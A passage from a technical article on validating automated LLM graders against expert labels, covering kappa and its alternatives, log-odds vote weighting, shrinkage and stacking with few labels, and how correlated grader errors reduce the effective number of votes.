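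Both replacements remove the low values. But they bring back the fault that kappa was meant to cure, as the 50 answers show:

| | Accuracy | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader above | 90% | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| A grader that passes everything | 94% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The grader that never finds a failure gets the better score on both PABAK and AC1. AC1 also depends on prevalence, but it rises as failures become rarer, whereas kappa falls. For the grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity, AC1 rises from 0.80 when half the answers fail to 0.88 when 5% do. The verbal bands for kappa therefore don't apply to AC1.

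*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises the argument over replacing kappa with AC1. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao ran simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they recommend it for small, lopsided samples. Vach and Gerke object that switching to AC1 changes the underlying model instead of giving a better estimate of the same thing. Their objection matters more for automated graders. It may be fair to credit two people for agreeing on hundreds of obvious passes if the only question is whether they apply a definition in the same way, but a grader meant to find failures should get very little credit for that.

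Studies differ on whether to report kappa when one label is much more common than the other. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omitted kappa because its validation sets were deliberately imbalanced, and reported raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reported kappa alongside raw agreement and AC1, although kappa was 0.000 wherever one annotator had used only the more common label. Reporting all three is better because readers can then see that the annotators had almost no examples of the rarer label to disagree about.

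Researchers also disagree about how many items are needed to estimate kappa. Eagan et al. concluded from simulations that kappa is unreliable on fewer than 400 items, or even 2,000. They counted an error whenever the sample's kappa was above a required threshold and the true kappa was below it, however small the difference. In response, He et al. measured how often a true kappa well below the threshold would pass. With 60 items and a threshold of 0.7, a true kappa of 0.6 passes 14% of the time and one of 0.5 passes 2.4% of the time. With 200 items, a true kappa of 0.6 passes only 3% of the time. He et al. conclude that small samples are acceptable for many purposes, particularly if researchers set the threshold higher than the value they need.

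This defence is fair, but the team's case is harder. In these simulations the two labels were about equally common, so the results don't apply to a set with three failures in 50. Checking whether a grader passes a threshold is also easier than ranking five graders whose true kappas may lie within 0.1 of each other.

AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible*, a page on a site that promotes AC1, takes the most pessimistic position. It argues that, however many items two raters label, some pattern of ratings gives kappa a standard error above 0.31. This is the worst case, and more labels do shrink the standard error if the failure rate stays fixed. But a team planning its labelling may not know the failure rate, and then it can't calculate in advance how many labels it will need.

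### What 21 graders showed

The largest recent study of kappa for automated graders, published by Norman and colleagues in June 2026, covers 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. The main test was *MT-Bench*, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. The graders matched the experts exactly 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two figures was 33 to 41 points for every grader, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

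Chance agreement explains only about half of the gap between exact match and kappa. If the three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and a grader that matched the experts 85% of the time would have a kappa of 0.78. The study reports a kappa of about 0.48 for such a grader, which corresponds to 65% agreement. The likely reason is that exact match leaves out the comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to keep them. For a typical strong grader, about 20 points of the gap come from including ties and about 17 from correcting for chance. The graders' difficulty with ties is a real weakness, but it differs from the one in the headline.

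Graders' ranks by kappa also changed a lot between benchmarks in the study, with 11 of the 21 moving by four or more places. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, falling 14 places according to the abstract and 15 according to the full results. It was fifth on MT-Bench and close to last on *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. Some movement is to be expected, because preferring the answer that people like and spotting the correct answer are different skills. But the MT-Bench ranks also meant little, because neighbouring graders' kappas differed by less than 0.01 on average, while the standard error of each kappa is about 0.015 with 2,391 comparisons. A team can therefore learn very little from a public leaderboard about how a grader will do on medicine questions.

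Kappa has fewer problems when graders choose between two answers shown in random order than when they mark answers pass or fail. With random order, the labels "first" and "second" are about equally common, and neither is a rare class that matters more.

### Graders that disagree with themselves

All these calculations treat a grader's verdict on an item as fixed, but many graders give different verdicts when run again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three models three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, each model's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times on 61% of items. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from 12 models and also found that scores changed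 with the random seed.

Norman and colleagues measured much higher consistency, with an average alpha of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. They used mostly newer models and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. A temperature of zero doesn't necessarily make a grader more accurate. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on factual errors in summaries, each model did slightly worse with random sampling off than in its average single run with sampling on. A majority vote over three runs improved balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) by one to three points.

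A grader can also make the same errors consistently. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement, at 0.99, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of comparisons in MT-Bench and 37% in JudgeBench.

In a small validation, rerunning a grader can change the result. If the grader in the 50-answer example graded one failing answer differently, its kappa would move from 0.23 to either 0.46 or −0.06, with the same prompt and expert labels. The team should run each grader several times on the labelled answers and report how much the results vary. If it plans to use a majority of three runs on all 5,000 answers, it should also use the majority of three runs when measuring agreement with the pharmacist.

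Kappa doesn't separate a grader's run-to-run noise from other disagreement. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested whether graders change their verdicts when someone rewords a safety policy. After the study subtracted run-to-run changes, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by the rewording. But the kappa between its verdicts under the two versions of the policy was only moderate, because kappa also counts run-to-run changes as disagreement.

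### Why kappa makes a poor weight

It is tempting to give each grader a weight equal to its kappa. All five graders mark the same 60 answers, so the comparison seems fair. But the result depends on how many of those answers fail, as these two invented graders show:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa if 50% fail | Kappa if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader C** | 95% | 85% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
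| **Grader D** | 70% | 98% | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Grader C would get more weight than Grader D on a balanced calibration set, but D would get about twice as much weight as C when few answers fail, even though neither grader has changed. This matters most when a team oversamples failures and then computes kappa without the sampling weights, because the result reflects a mix of answers that its graders will never score in use.

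Kappa is also on the wrong scale for weighting votes. If half the answers fail, graders that are 90% and 80% accurate on both passing and failing answers have kappas of 0.80 and 0.60, a ratio of 1.3. Log-odds weights, which are best when errors are independent and symmetric, would be 2.20 and 1.39, a ratio of 1.6.

Kappa alone also doesn't show which class the errors fall in. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests AI-written programs that search code for bugs, published all four cells of the confusion matrix for each of six sets of 100 validation items. Two of the sets have almost the same kappa, 0.82 and 0.81. In the first, the grader caught 23 of 28 positives and wrongly flagged 2 of 72 negatives. In the second, it caught 65 of 68 positives and wrongly flagged 5 of 32 negatives. On the team's 5,000 answers, of which 1,000 fail, a grader with the first set's error rates would miss about 180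 failures and raise about 110 false alarms. With the second set's error rates, it would miss about 45 failures and raise about 625 false alarms.

Other summary scores have the same fault. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested models that decide which studies belong in a literature review. It reports how many relevant studies each model wrongly excluded, because this number can differ greatly between models with similar F1 scores. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of included studies that are relevant. The direction of a grader's errors also affects how much each of its verdicts should count in a vote. If 5% of answers fail, a "fail" from Grader D is right 65% of the time and a "fail" from Grader C only 25%, but a "pass" from C is almost never wrong, so a single weight for each grader can't reflect how reliable its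 different verdicts are.

It is better for the team to publish the four cells of the two-by-two table and explain how it chose the labelled items. Readers can then calculate sensitivity, specificity and kappa, and estimate the results for a different failure rate. Sensitivity and specificity should each have an interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples because it never goes below 0% or above 100%. For Grader A, sensitivity is 75% (Wilson interval 47% to 91%, from 12 failures) and specificity is 81% (68% to 90%, from 48 passes). The team can also report kappa with a bootstrap interval, mainly so that readers can compare it with the kappa between two experts on the same answers.

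## Turning agreement into weights without overfitting

Suppose the most accurate of three graders fails an answer and the other two pass it. Whether its vote should outweigh theirs depends on how much more accurate it is, and an exact formula can determine this if the team knows every grader's accuracy. With a few dozen expert labels, the team can only estimate those accuracies, and weights based on the estimates can do worse than equal weights.

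### The log-odds weight

The formula comes from the odds form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a claim by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that an answer truly fails, and its odds before any verdict are π/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence of failure.

Assume that grader *i* has the same accuracy *aᵢ* on failing answers as on passing ones, so that its errors are symmetric. It then gives "fail" to a share *aᵢ* of the failing answers and a share 1 − *aᵢ* of the passing ones. Its "fail" multiplies the odds of failure by *aᵢ*/(1 − *aᵢ*), and its "pass" divides them by the same number. Assume also conditional independence: once the true label is known, one grader's error says nothing about another's. The graders' factors then multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

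ln(odds of failure) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + Σ *sᵢwᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = ln(*aᵢ*/(1 − *aᵢ*)).

Here *sᵢ* is +1 if grader *i* fails the answer and −1 if it passes it. The team should call the answer a failure when the total is above zero. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that this rule is optimal when the accuracies are known. Each weight depends only on that grader's own accuracy, so adding a sixth grader would not change the other five weights.

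The prevalence term is zero when half the answers fail. At the team's 20% failure rate, it is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, which cancels the weight of one grader that is 80% accurate. If three such graders vote 2 to 1 for "fail", the answer is equally likely to be good or bad, but a weighted majority that ignores prevalence would label it a failure.

A grader that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that does worse than chance gets a negative weight. At 40% accuracy the weight is −0.41, so a "pass" from that grader counts as mild evidence of failure. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) compares such a grader to a sensor that has drifted far enough to be reliably wrong. This could happen if the grader's prompt reversed the scoring scale. But on a small calibration set, a negative weight often arises by chance. A grader that is truly 60% accurate has a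 13% chance of scoring below 50% on 20 labels. It is safer to set a negative weight to zero and check the grader's prompt for errors.

When a grader's sensitivity and specificity differ, it needs two weights, ln(sensitivity/(1 − specificity)) for a "fail" and ln(specificity/(1 − sensitivity)) for a "pass". Grader C, with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, gets 1.85 for a "fail" and 2.83 for a "pass". Grader D, with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity, gets 3.56 for a "fail" and 1.18 for a "pass". Two weights are harder to estimate than one. Grader A caught 9 of the 12 failures that the pharmacist found, which gives its "pass" a weight of 1.18. Catching one fewer would have lowered that weight to 0.89, and catching one more would have raised it to 1.58.

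### The cost of estimating the weights

On a set where half the answers fail, three graders with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% would get weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The first grader always outvotes the other two, whose combined weight is only 1.70, so the panel is as accurate as its best member, at 90%. A plain majority vote would be right 86.8% of the time.

Suppose the first grader's 90% accuracy came from 27 correct verdicts on 30 labels. The Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from 74% to 97%. At 74%, its weight would be 1.05, and the other two graders should outvote it when they agree. Letting the first grader decide alone would then give 74% accuracy, compared with 80% for a plain majority. The first grader should overrule the other two only if its true accuracy is above 84.5%, a threshold well inside the interval.

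The standard error of a log-odds weight is approximately

1 / √(*n* *a*(1 − *a*)).

With 30 labels, the standard error of a grader's log-odds weight is 0.40 if the grader is 70% accurate and 0.61 if it is 90% accurate, so the largest weights are the least certain. A grader that matches all 30 labels gets an infinite weight, which happens to a 90% accurate grader about 4% of the time.

Even so, fitting can be worthwhile. If the graders' true accuracies are 90%, 70% and 70%, weights fitted on 30 labels give the first grader the deciding vote in about 73 of 100 samples and raise the panel's average accuracy to about 89%, two points above a plain majority. If all three graders are truly 80% accurate, a plain majority is right 89.6% of the time, and fitting lowers average accuracy by 1.3 points because it gives one grader the deciding vote in about 13 of 100 samples. Before it has any labels,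 the team doesn't know which case applies.

Rough weights often work nearly as well as exact ones because small changes rarely alter which groups of graders can outvote the rest. Abramowitz and colleagues note that five voters allow only seven different weighted majority rules. In their example, the voters have accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The optimal weights let the last voter decide alone, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for a simple majority. Abramowitz and colleagues then set the weights by how often each voter would agree with an assessor who is right only 60% of the time. These weights are far too small, and the other four voters together can now outvote the best one, but accuracy is still 89.8%.

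That assessor plays the same role as an expert who makes mistakes. If the pharmacist errs on 10% of answers, the weights of the graders with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% shrink to 1.52, 0.66 and 0.66, and the first still outvotes the other two combined. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that any assessor better than chance gives the weights the right order and signs. The proof assumes that the assessor's errors are independent of the voters' errors, and it does not account for sampling error.

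Their simulations also give a rough idea of how much weighting can help. With five voters, weighting raised accuracy from 89.7% to 93.6% when the voters' accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and from 64.7% to 67.3% when they clustered just above 50%. An evaluator who has to estimate the weights from labels would gain less.

### The luckiest of ten graders

Differences between graders look larger on a small calibration set than they are. Suppose ten graders are all truly 75% accurate, with independent errors, and a team scores them on 40 labels. Each score has a standard error of 6.8 points, and on average the highest of the ten is about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy and the lowest about as far below it. The best grader would then appear to be about 85% accurate and the worst about 64%. Their log-odds weights would be about 1.7 and 0.6, so one grader would get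 about three times the weight of another that is equally accurate.

With 400 labels, the best of the ten would appear about 78% accurate. With 40 labels and 100 candidates, the best would appear about 91% accurate. Every prompt that the team tries on the labels is another candidate, so a search over ten models with ten prompts each has 100 candidates, even if only ten models appear in the final report. The bias is smaller when graders make many of the same mistakes, because their scores then rise and fall together.

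Zhu and colleagues show that when a team chooses among fitted panels, the chosen panel's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most an amount that grows with √(ln *C* / *n*), where *C* is the number of candidates and *n* is the number of labels used to choose. Going from 10 candidates to 100 doubles ln *C*, so keeping the same bound takes roughly twice as many labels. This worst-case bound is too loose to predict the added error with 40 labels, but it shows why it helps to keep the list of candidates short. The team could also avoid selection by keeping every grader, as Li argues in work that Zhu and colleagues cite.

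### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI graders existed. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, as in regression. An "improper" model gets its weights some other way, such as by setting them all equal. Dawes reports that even improper models predicted better than clinicians' intuition, and that equal weighting is "quite robust".

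Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the example of a model that predicted whether couples were happy from how often they had sex and how often they argued, with equal and opposite weights. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse, so the model was right about 40 of 42 couples.

Daniel Kahneman claims in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that equal weights often predict new cases better than regression weights do. This claim, which Cook quotes on a mathematics blog, is stronger than the claim that equal weights beat intuition. Equal weights require every input to be positively related to the outcome and all inputs to be on a comparable scale. A panel of pass-or-fail graders usually meets both conditions.

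Economists have a similar finding, called the forecast combination puzzle, that a plain average of several forecasts often does as well as a combination with weights estimated from past errors. This is partly because the best weights are often only slightly better than equal ones. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only about 4% higher.

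Estimated weights beat equal ones only if estimating them adds less error than that small difference. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, estimated weights need about 23 past cases to do as well on average as equal ones. If the variances are 1 and 1.2 instead, they need about 119. So when graders are closer in quality, a team needs more labels before weighting helps, and gains less from it.

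The proof that log-odds weights are optimal assumes known accuracies, so it doesn't contradict any of this. *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2015) treats unknown accuracies as a separate problem and analyses two approaches. The frequentist approach estimates the accuracies from the data alone, and the Bayesian one also uses a prior belief about them.

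### Shrinking the estimates

The simplest Bayesian remedy adds imaginary labels to each grader's results before computing its weight. A Beta prior, a standard way to express a belief about a proportion, does exactly this. With a Beta(α, β) prior, a grader that matched *k* of *n* labels gets the weight

ln((*k* + α) / (*n* − *k* + β)),

as if it had also matched α imaginary labels and missed β. The table compares two priors. Beta(1, 1) adds one match and one miss, which pulls each grader slightly towards 50%. Beta(15, 5) adds 20 labels at 75% accuracy, and it suits a team that expects most graders' true accuracies to be within about 9 points of 75%.

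| Matched, out of 30 | No prior | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(15, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | infinite | 3.43 | 2.20 |
| 27 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| 21 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

With no prior or with Beta(1, 1), the grader with 27 matches outvotes two graders with 21 each. With Beta(15, 5) it doesn't, because their combined weight (0.94 + 0.94) is more than its 1.66. The result here depends on the prior, so the team should choose it before seeing the scores.

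Partial pooling avoids guessing the prior's strength by estimating it from the graders themselves. Suppose the team's five graders matched the pharmacist on 51, 48, 47, 45 and 44 of the 60 answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the average accuracy, which is 47/60 = 78.3%.
2. Find the variance of the five measured accuracies, which is 0.0021.
3. Find the variance that sampling error alone would produce, which is 0.783 × 0.217 / 60 = 0.0028.
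4. Subtract the second variance from the first. What remains estimates how much the graders truly differ.

The result is below zero, so the team should treat it as zero. The graders differ no more than five equally good graders would by chance, so they should get equal weights, even though the raw log-odds weights would range from 1.01 to 1.73.

If the counts were 55, 50, 47, 43 and 40, the variance would be 0.0096, and sampling error would account for 0.0028 of it. About 70% of the spread would be real, so each grader's accuracy should keep 70% of its distance from the average. The best grader's accuracy would shrink from 91.7% to 87.7%, and the worst's would rise from 66.7% to 70.1%. Their weights would be 1.96 and 0.85 instead of 2.40 and 0.69.

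Step 3 assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If they share many errors, chance produces less spread between them than the formula predicts, and the method shrinks too much. A fuller model can account for shared errors. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) describes Bayesian regression models in which each grader has its own effect, nested within a group such as "automated" or "human", and each item can have an effect too. The paper demonstrates these models on simulated scores. A team could fit the same kind of model to whether each grader matched the expert on each item, and would get a range of plausible accuracies for each grader instead of a single figure.

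### Stacking with a penalty

Log-odds weights and shrinkage treat each grader separately. Stacking fits all the weights at once, usually with a logistic regression that predicts the expert label from the graders' verdicts. If two graders nearly always agree, the regression can avoid counting the same evidence twice. It can also estimate the prevalence term.

The price is more freedom to fit noise. Five graders and an intercept make six coefficients, and the team has only 12 failures to fit them on. An ordinary regression could easily give a good grader a negative weight. Ridge stacking limits this by adding a penalty to the quantity that the regression minimises:

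prediction loss + λ Σ *wᵢ*².

A larger λ pulls all the weights towards zero. For a panel, it makes more sense to penalise Σ(*wᵢ* − *w̄*)², where *w̄* is the average weight, because a large λ then leads to equal weights instead of to no weights at all. The team can choose λ like this:

1. Divide the 60 labelled answers into five folds with similar numbers of failures, and keep answers from the same conversation together.
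2. For each of a few values of λ, fit the regression on four folds and predict the fifth, until every fold has had its turn.
3. Compute the average squared error of the predictions for each λ, with its standard error.
4. Take the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.
5. Refit on all 60 answers with that λ.

Step 4 chooses the simpler model when the labels can't distinguish between two candidates. The error from step 3 is a slightly optimistic estimate of the finished panel's error because it was also used to choose λ.

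### Seven graders on four benchmarks

In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues published the most thorough test of how complex a panel should be. Their seven graders were six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and the stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash. Three of the four benchmarks consist of paired answers. *RewardBench* has the preferred and rejected answers described earlier, *LLMBar* tests whether graders can identify the answer that follows the instructions, and *Arena100K* has votes from users of Chatbot Arena. The fourth, *SummEval*, has human scores from 1 to 5 for the coherence of summaries.

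The study compared simple ways of combining the graders' verdicts against a table with one cell for each pattern of verdicts. For example, one pattern is all seven graders choosing the first answer, and another is six choosing the first and DeepSeek choosing the second. Each cell's prediction is the average human label of the calibration items with that pattern, adjusted slightly towards the overall average. The table can represent any relationship between verdicts and labels, including ones in which the effect of one grader's vote depends on another's. But seven graders that can each answer "first", "second" or "tie" produce 3⁷ = 2,187 patterns, and on a five-point scale they produce 78,125. For a pattern that never occurred in the calibration set, the prediction is just the overall average.

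The simple methods included an equal-weight mean, log-odds weights, ridge stacking and logistic stacking. For the log-odds weights, Zhu and colleagues used the Beta(1, 1) prior and kept every estimated accuracy between 5% and 95%, so no weight could exceed 2.94. Most of the simple methods, including the equal-weight mean, then used the labels to fit a curve that turned the combined vote into a probability.

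Each experiment used the three blocks of labels for ordering, fitting and choosing, and held back a fourth to test the choice. The study varied only the size of the fitting block, using four to six sizes per benchmark, for 20 settings in all. It repeated each setting on 30 random splits and measured the mean squared error of the predictions.

The simple methods had lower error than the table in 16 of the 20 settings, and in 11 of those the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The table had lower error in the other four settings, one on SummEval and three on Arena100K, but those differences were too small to be clear. The largest gap was on LLMBar with 300 fitting labels, where the table's error was 0.204 and the simple methods' was 0.183. The intervals are probably too narrow because the 30 splits reuse the same items, but the simple methods consistently had lower error on RewardBench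 and LLMBar.

The shortage of labels is only part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues also let each side pick its best candidate using the test labels, which no real team could do, and the table still had no material advantage in any of the 20 settings. Adding products of pairs of verdicts to the stacking models didn't help either. These benchmarks seem to contain little interaction between graders for a complex model to find.

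Equal weights did well on most of the benchmarks too. These are the errors with the largest fitting block, using all seven graders except in the first row:

| | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single grader | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Equal weights | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.021 | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Ridge stacking | 0.023 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.231 |
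| Logistic stacking | 0.021 | 0.181 | 0.059 | 0.228 |
| Table of patterns | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.245 |

On RewardBench and Arena100K, equal weights were within 0.003 of the best method, even with 400 to 800 labels available for fitting. On SummEval they were within 0.004. On LLMBar, however, the equal-weight panel did little better than predicting 50% for every pair, which would give an error of 0.25, and fitted weights were much better. This is probably because the graders differ much more in quality on LLMBar. Adding DeepSeek to the six smaller models cut the table's error there from 0.226 to 0.204, a far bigger change than on RewardBench or SummEval.

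The study used far more labels than its smallest fitting blocks contained. On LLMBar, the smallest fitting block had 20 labels, but the study used another 100 to order the graders and 100 to choose the method. On RewardBench, the smallest fitting block had 50 labels, and the blocks for ordering and choosing had 300 each. Each paired comparison appears twice in the data, once in each order, so the number of separate human judgments is about half the number of labels. The results therefore don't show what a team with 60 labels in total should expect.

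For moderate budgets, Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing the labels 1:2:1 between ordering, fitting and choosing. The exact split mattered little in their tests. With 500 labels on LLMBar, four splits gave errors between 0.186 and 0.188. With the team's 60 labels, the same ratio would leave 15 for choosing, which is too few to distinguish methods unless they differ greatly.

The study also included a simulation designed to favor the table. Seven simulated graders gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the true label depended on the parity of six of them, roughly whether the number of "yes" verdicts was odd or even. Changing any one of those six verdicts reverses the answer, so a weighted sum can't capture the rule. With 16 fitting labels, 77% of the test items had a verdict pattern absent from the fitting data, and the table's error was 0.224. With 512 labels, no pattern was new, and the error fell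 to 0.061. The table had lower error than the simple methods at every number of fitting labels, by as much as 0.123.

A real panel is unlikely to follow such a rule, because a "fail" from Grader A would then count against an answer or in its favor depending on five other verdicts. Smaller interactions are plausible. For example, one grader might be reliable only on answers that another has flagged. But a team would need hundreds of labels to detect such interactions.

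### What a few dozen labels can fit

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a few dozen labels are enough for a correction with very few parameters. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) introduced a method called Bridge and tested it with 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels, correcting six graders one at a time instead of combining them. Bridge turns a grader's stated or sampled probabilities for each score into a single number, then fits a regression that maps this number onto the human scores. Its basic form has five parameters on a five-point scale and three when the options are "first", "tie" and "second".

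Maia Polo and colleagues averaged the results over the graders and 10 random draws of the labels. The corrected judgments consistently beat the raw ones on accuracy, on calibration (whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time) and on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. Bridge also matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression on the grader's probabilities. It did especially well on *BigGen Bench*, a set of answers with human scores from 1 to 5. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute this to the model's built-in structure, such as the order of the scores (a 4 lies between a 3 and a 5). They used all the labels in each draw for fitting and evaluated the results on a separate, much larger test set. A team with only 20 labels would have no such test set and couldn't tell whether its correction had worked.

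Larger versions of the model needed far more data. Maia Polo and colleagues also used Bridge to look for features, such as length or bold text, that graders and people value differently. With a tenth of the data (a few hundred labels), Bridge found only 14% of the differences it found with the full data on BigGen Bench, and 8% on Chatbot Arena.

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, fitted three parameters to combine repeated verdicts from one model. On two tasks that they examined closely, the error fell quickly as the number of labels rose from 20 to between 60 and 80, and hardly changed after 100. Most of the benefit came from the first 20 labels. With those, the error on a translation task was about 0.60, compared with 0.65 for a majority vote over the same verdicts, and all the further labels together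 reduced it by only about 0.02. This is an easier problem than weighting five graders, because with a single model there were no separate graders to rank.

The fitted parameters did not always carry over to other tasks. Parameters fitted on questions about factual accuracy worked poorly on other parts of the same benchmark, even though the true labels had similar frequencies. Weights from an earlier project may therefore be a poor substitute for new labels.

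### When to keep equal weights

Zhu and colleagues tested a rule for small budgets. They chose a default method in advance, based only on the type of task, and switched to an alternative only if its cross-validation error plus one standard error was below the default's error minus one standard error. They compared this rule with always using the candidate that did best in cross-validation.

With 64 labels, free choice did worse than keeping the default on all four benchmarks (e.g. 0.214 against 0.205 on LLMBar and 0.032 against 0.025 on RewardBench). The guarded rule did better than free choice on all four and switched away from the default in at most a quarter of the splits. With 16 labels, free choice beat the default only on LLMBar. These results come from 12 splits, so the small differences mean little.

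The default in that test was log-odds weights for paired answers and ridge stacking for scores, not equal weights. The results therefore favour fixing the method in advance, whichever method it is. On LLMBar, log-odds weights fitted on 64 labels had an error of 0.205, compared with 0.245 for equal weights with 300 labels used to fit the final curve. A few dozen labels can be enough to show that graders differ when the differences are large.

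For the team with 60 labels, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Take equal weights as the default, and leave out any grader that does no better than chance.
2. Estimate how much the remaining graders truly differ, using partial pooling. If the estimate is zero, stop.
3. Otherwise, fit one alternative, such as log-odds weights with shrinkage. Don't try several.
4. Use cross-validation to find the answers on which the two votes differ, and count how often each is right.
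5. Switch only if the alternative wins by more than chance would explain.

Step 1 matters because a simple majority vote works poorly when some graders are poor. Abramowitz and colleagues cite evidence that majority voting is close to optimal when every voter is better than chance, but note that this is no longer true when some voters are worse than chance.

Step 4 shows that 60 labels provide little evidence. A weighted vote and an equal vote by the same five graders will usually agree, and they might differ on six of the 60 answers. If the weighted vote is right on four of those and the equal vote on two, the gain is 3.3 points with a standard error of 4.1. If the two votes were equally accurate, the weighted vote would still come out ahead by 5 to 1 or better 11% of the time. If the votes differ on 10% of answers and the weighted one is truly three points better, the team would need about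 440 labels for the gain to reach two standard errors.

In simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues, adding a fourth voter to a simple majority of three didn't help, because it only created ties that were broken at random. A middle course for an even number of graders is to keep equal weights but let the most accurate grader break ties. The expert labels then only have to identify one good grader, and choosing the wrong one affects only the tied answers.

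## When graders make the same mistakes

Adding log-odds weights counts every vote as new evidence. Suppose Grader E is 90% accurate, while Graders F and G are each 80% accurate but are the same model with two nearly identical prompts, so they always give the same verdict. If half the answers fail, the three weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 1.39. F and G together outvote E by 2.77 to 2.20, so the panel is only 80% accurate. Each weight is correct for its own grader, but adding F's and G's weights counts the same evidence twice. If the panel counted their shared verdict once, E would outvote it and the panel would be 90% accurate.

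*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that this kind of vote can fail even when each grader's accuracy is known exactly. In its extreme case, every grader is right half the time on both classes, so every log-odds weight is zero. But the graders nearly all vote the same way on one class and split on the other, so how much they agree reveals the class. If the dependence between graders is the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that discount repeated evidence.

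### The effective number of votes

A simple measure of the problem is the effective number of votes,

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the mean correlation between their errors. To find *r*, give each grader a 1 for every labelled item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, correlate these lists for every pair of graders, and take the average. The formula has the same form as the one for several answers from one conversation. Independent graders (*r* = 0) give *k* votes, and identical graders (*r* = 1) give one.

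Nine graders whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five are equivalent to 1.95, and adding more graders can never raise the total above 1/*r* = 2.56. If two graders are each 80% accurate, a correlation of 0.391 means that both are wrong on about 10% of answers, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. When one is wrong, the other is wrong about half the time.

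Calculating the number of effective graders requires the correlation between graders' errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) instead uses the correlation between their scores. It reports means of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 for 13 graders on three datasets, and derives a ceiling of 1.4 to 2 effective graders. But good graders' scores should correlate because some answers are better than others, so this calculation overstates how redundant a panel is.

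### Nine models, about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from Kohli, who published the main study of this problem in May 2026. Nine models from seven families graded 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the grader decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations for a story's ending. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The nine models also graded 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

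Kohli predicted how independent graders would perform by estimating each grader's error pattern separately for three levels of human disagreement, then simulating independent votes from those patterns.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
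| Accuracy-weighted vote | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent graders | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

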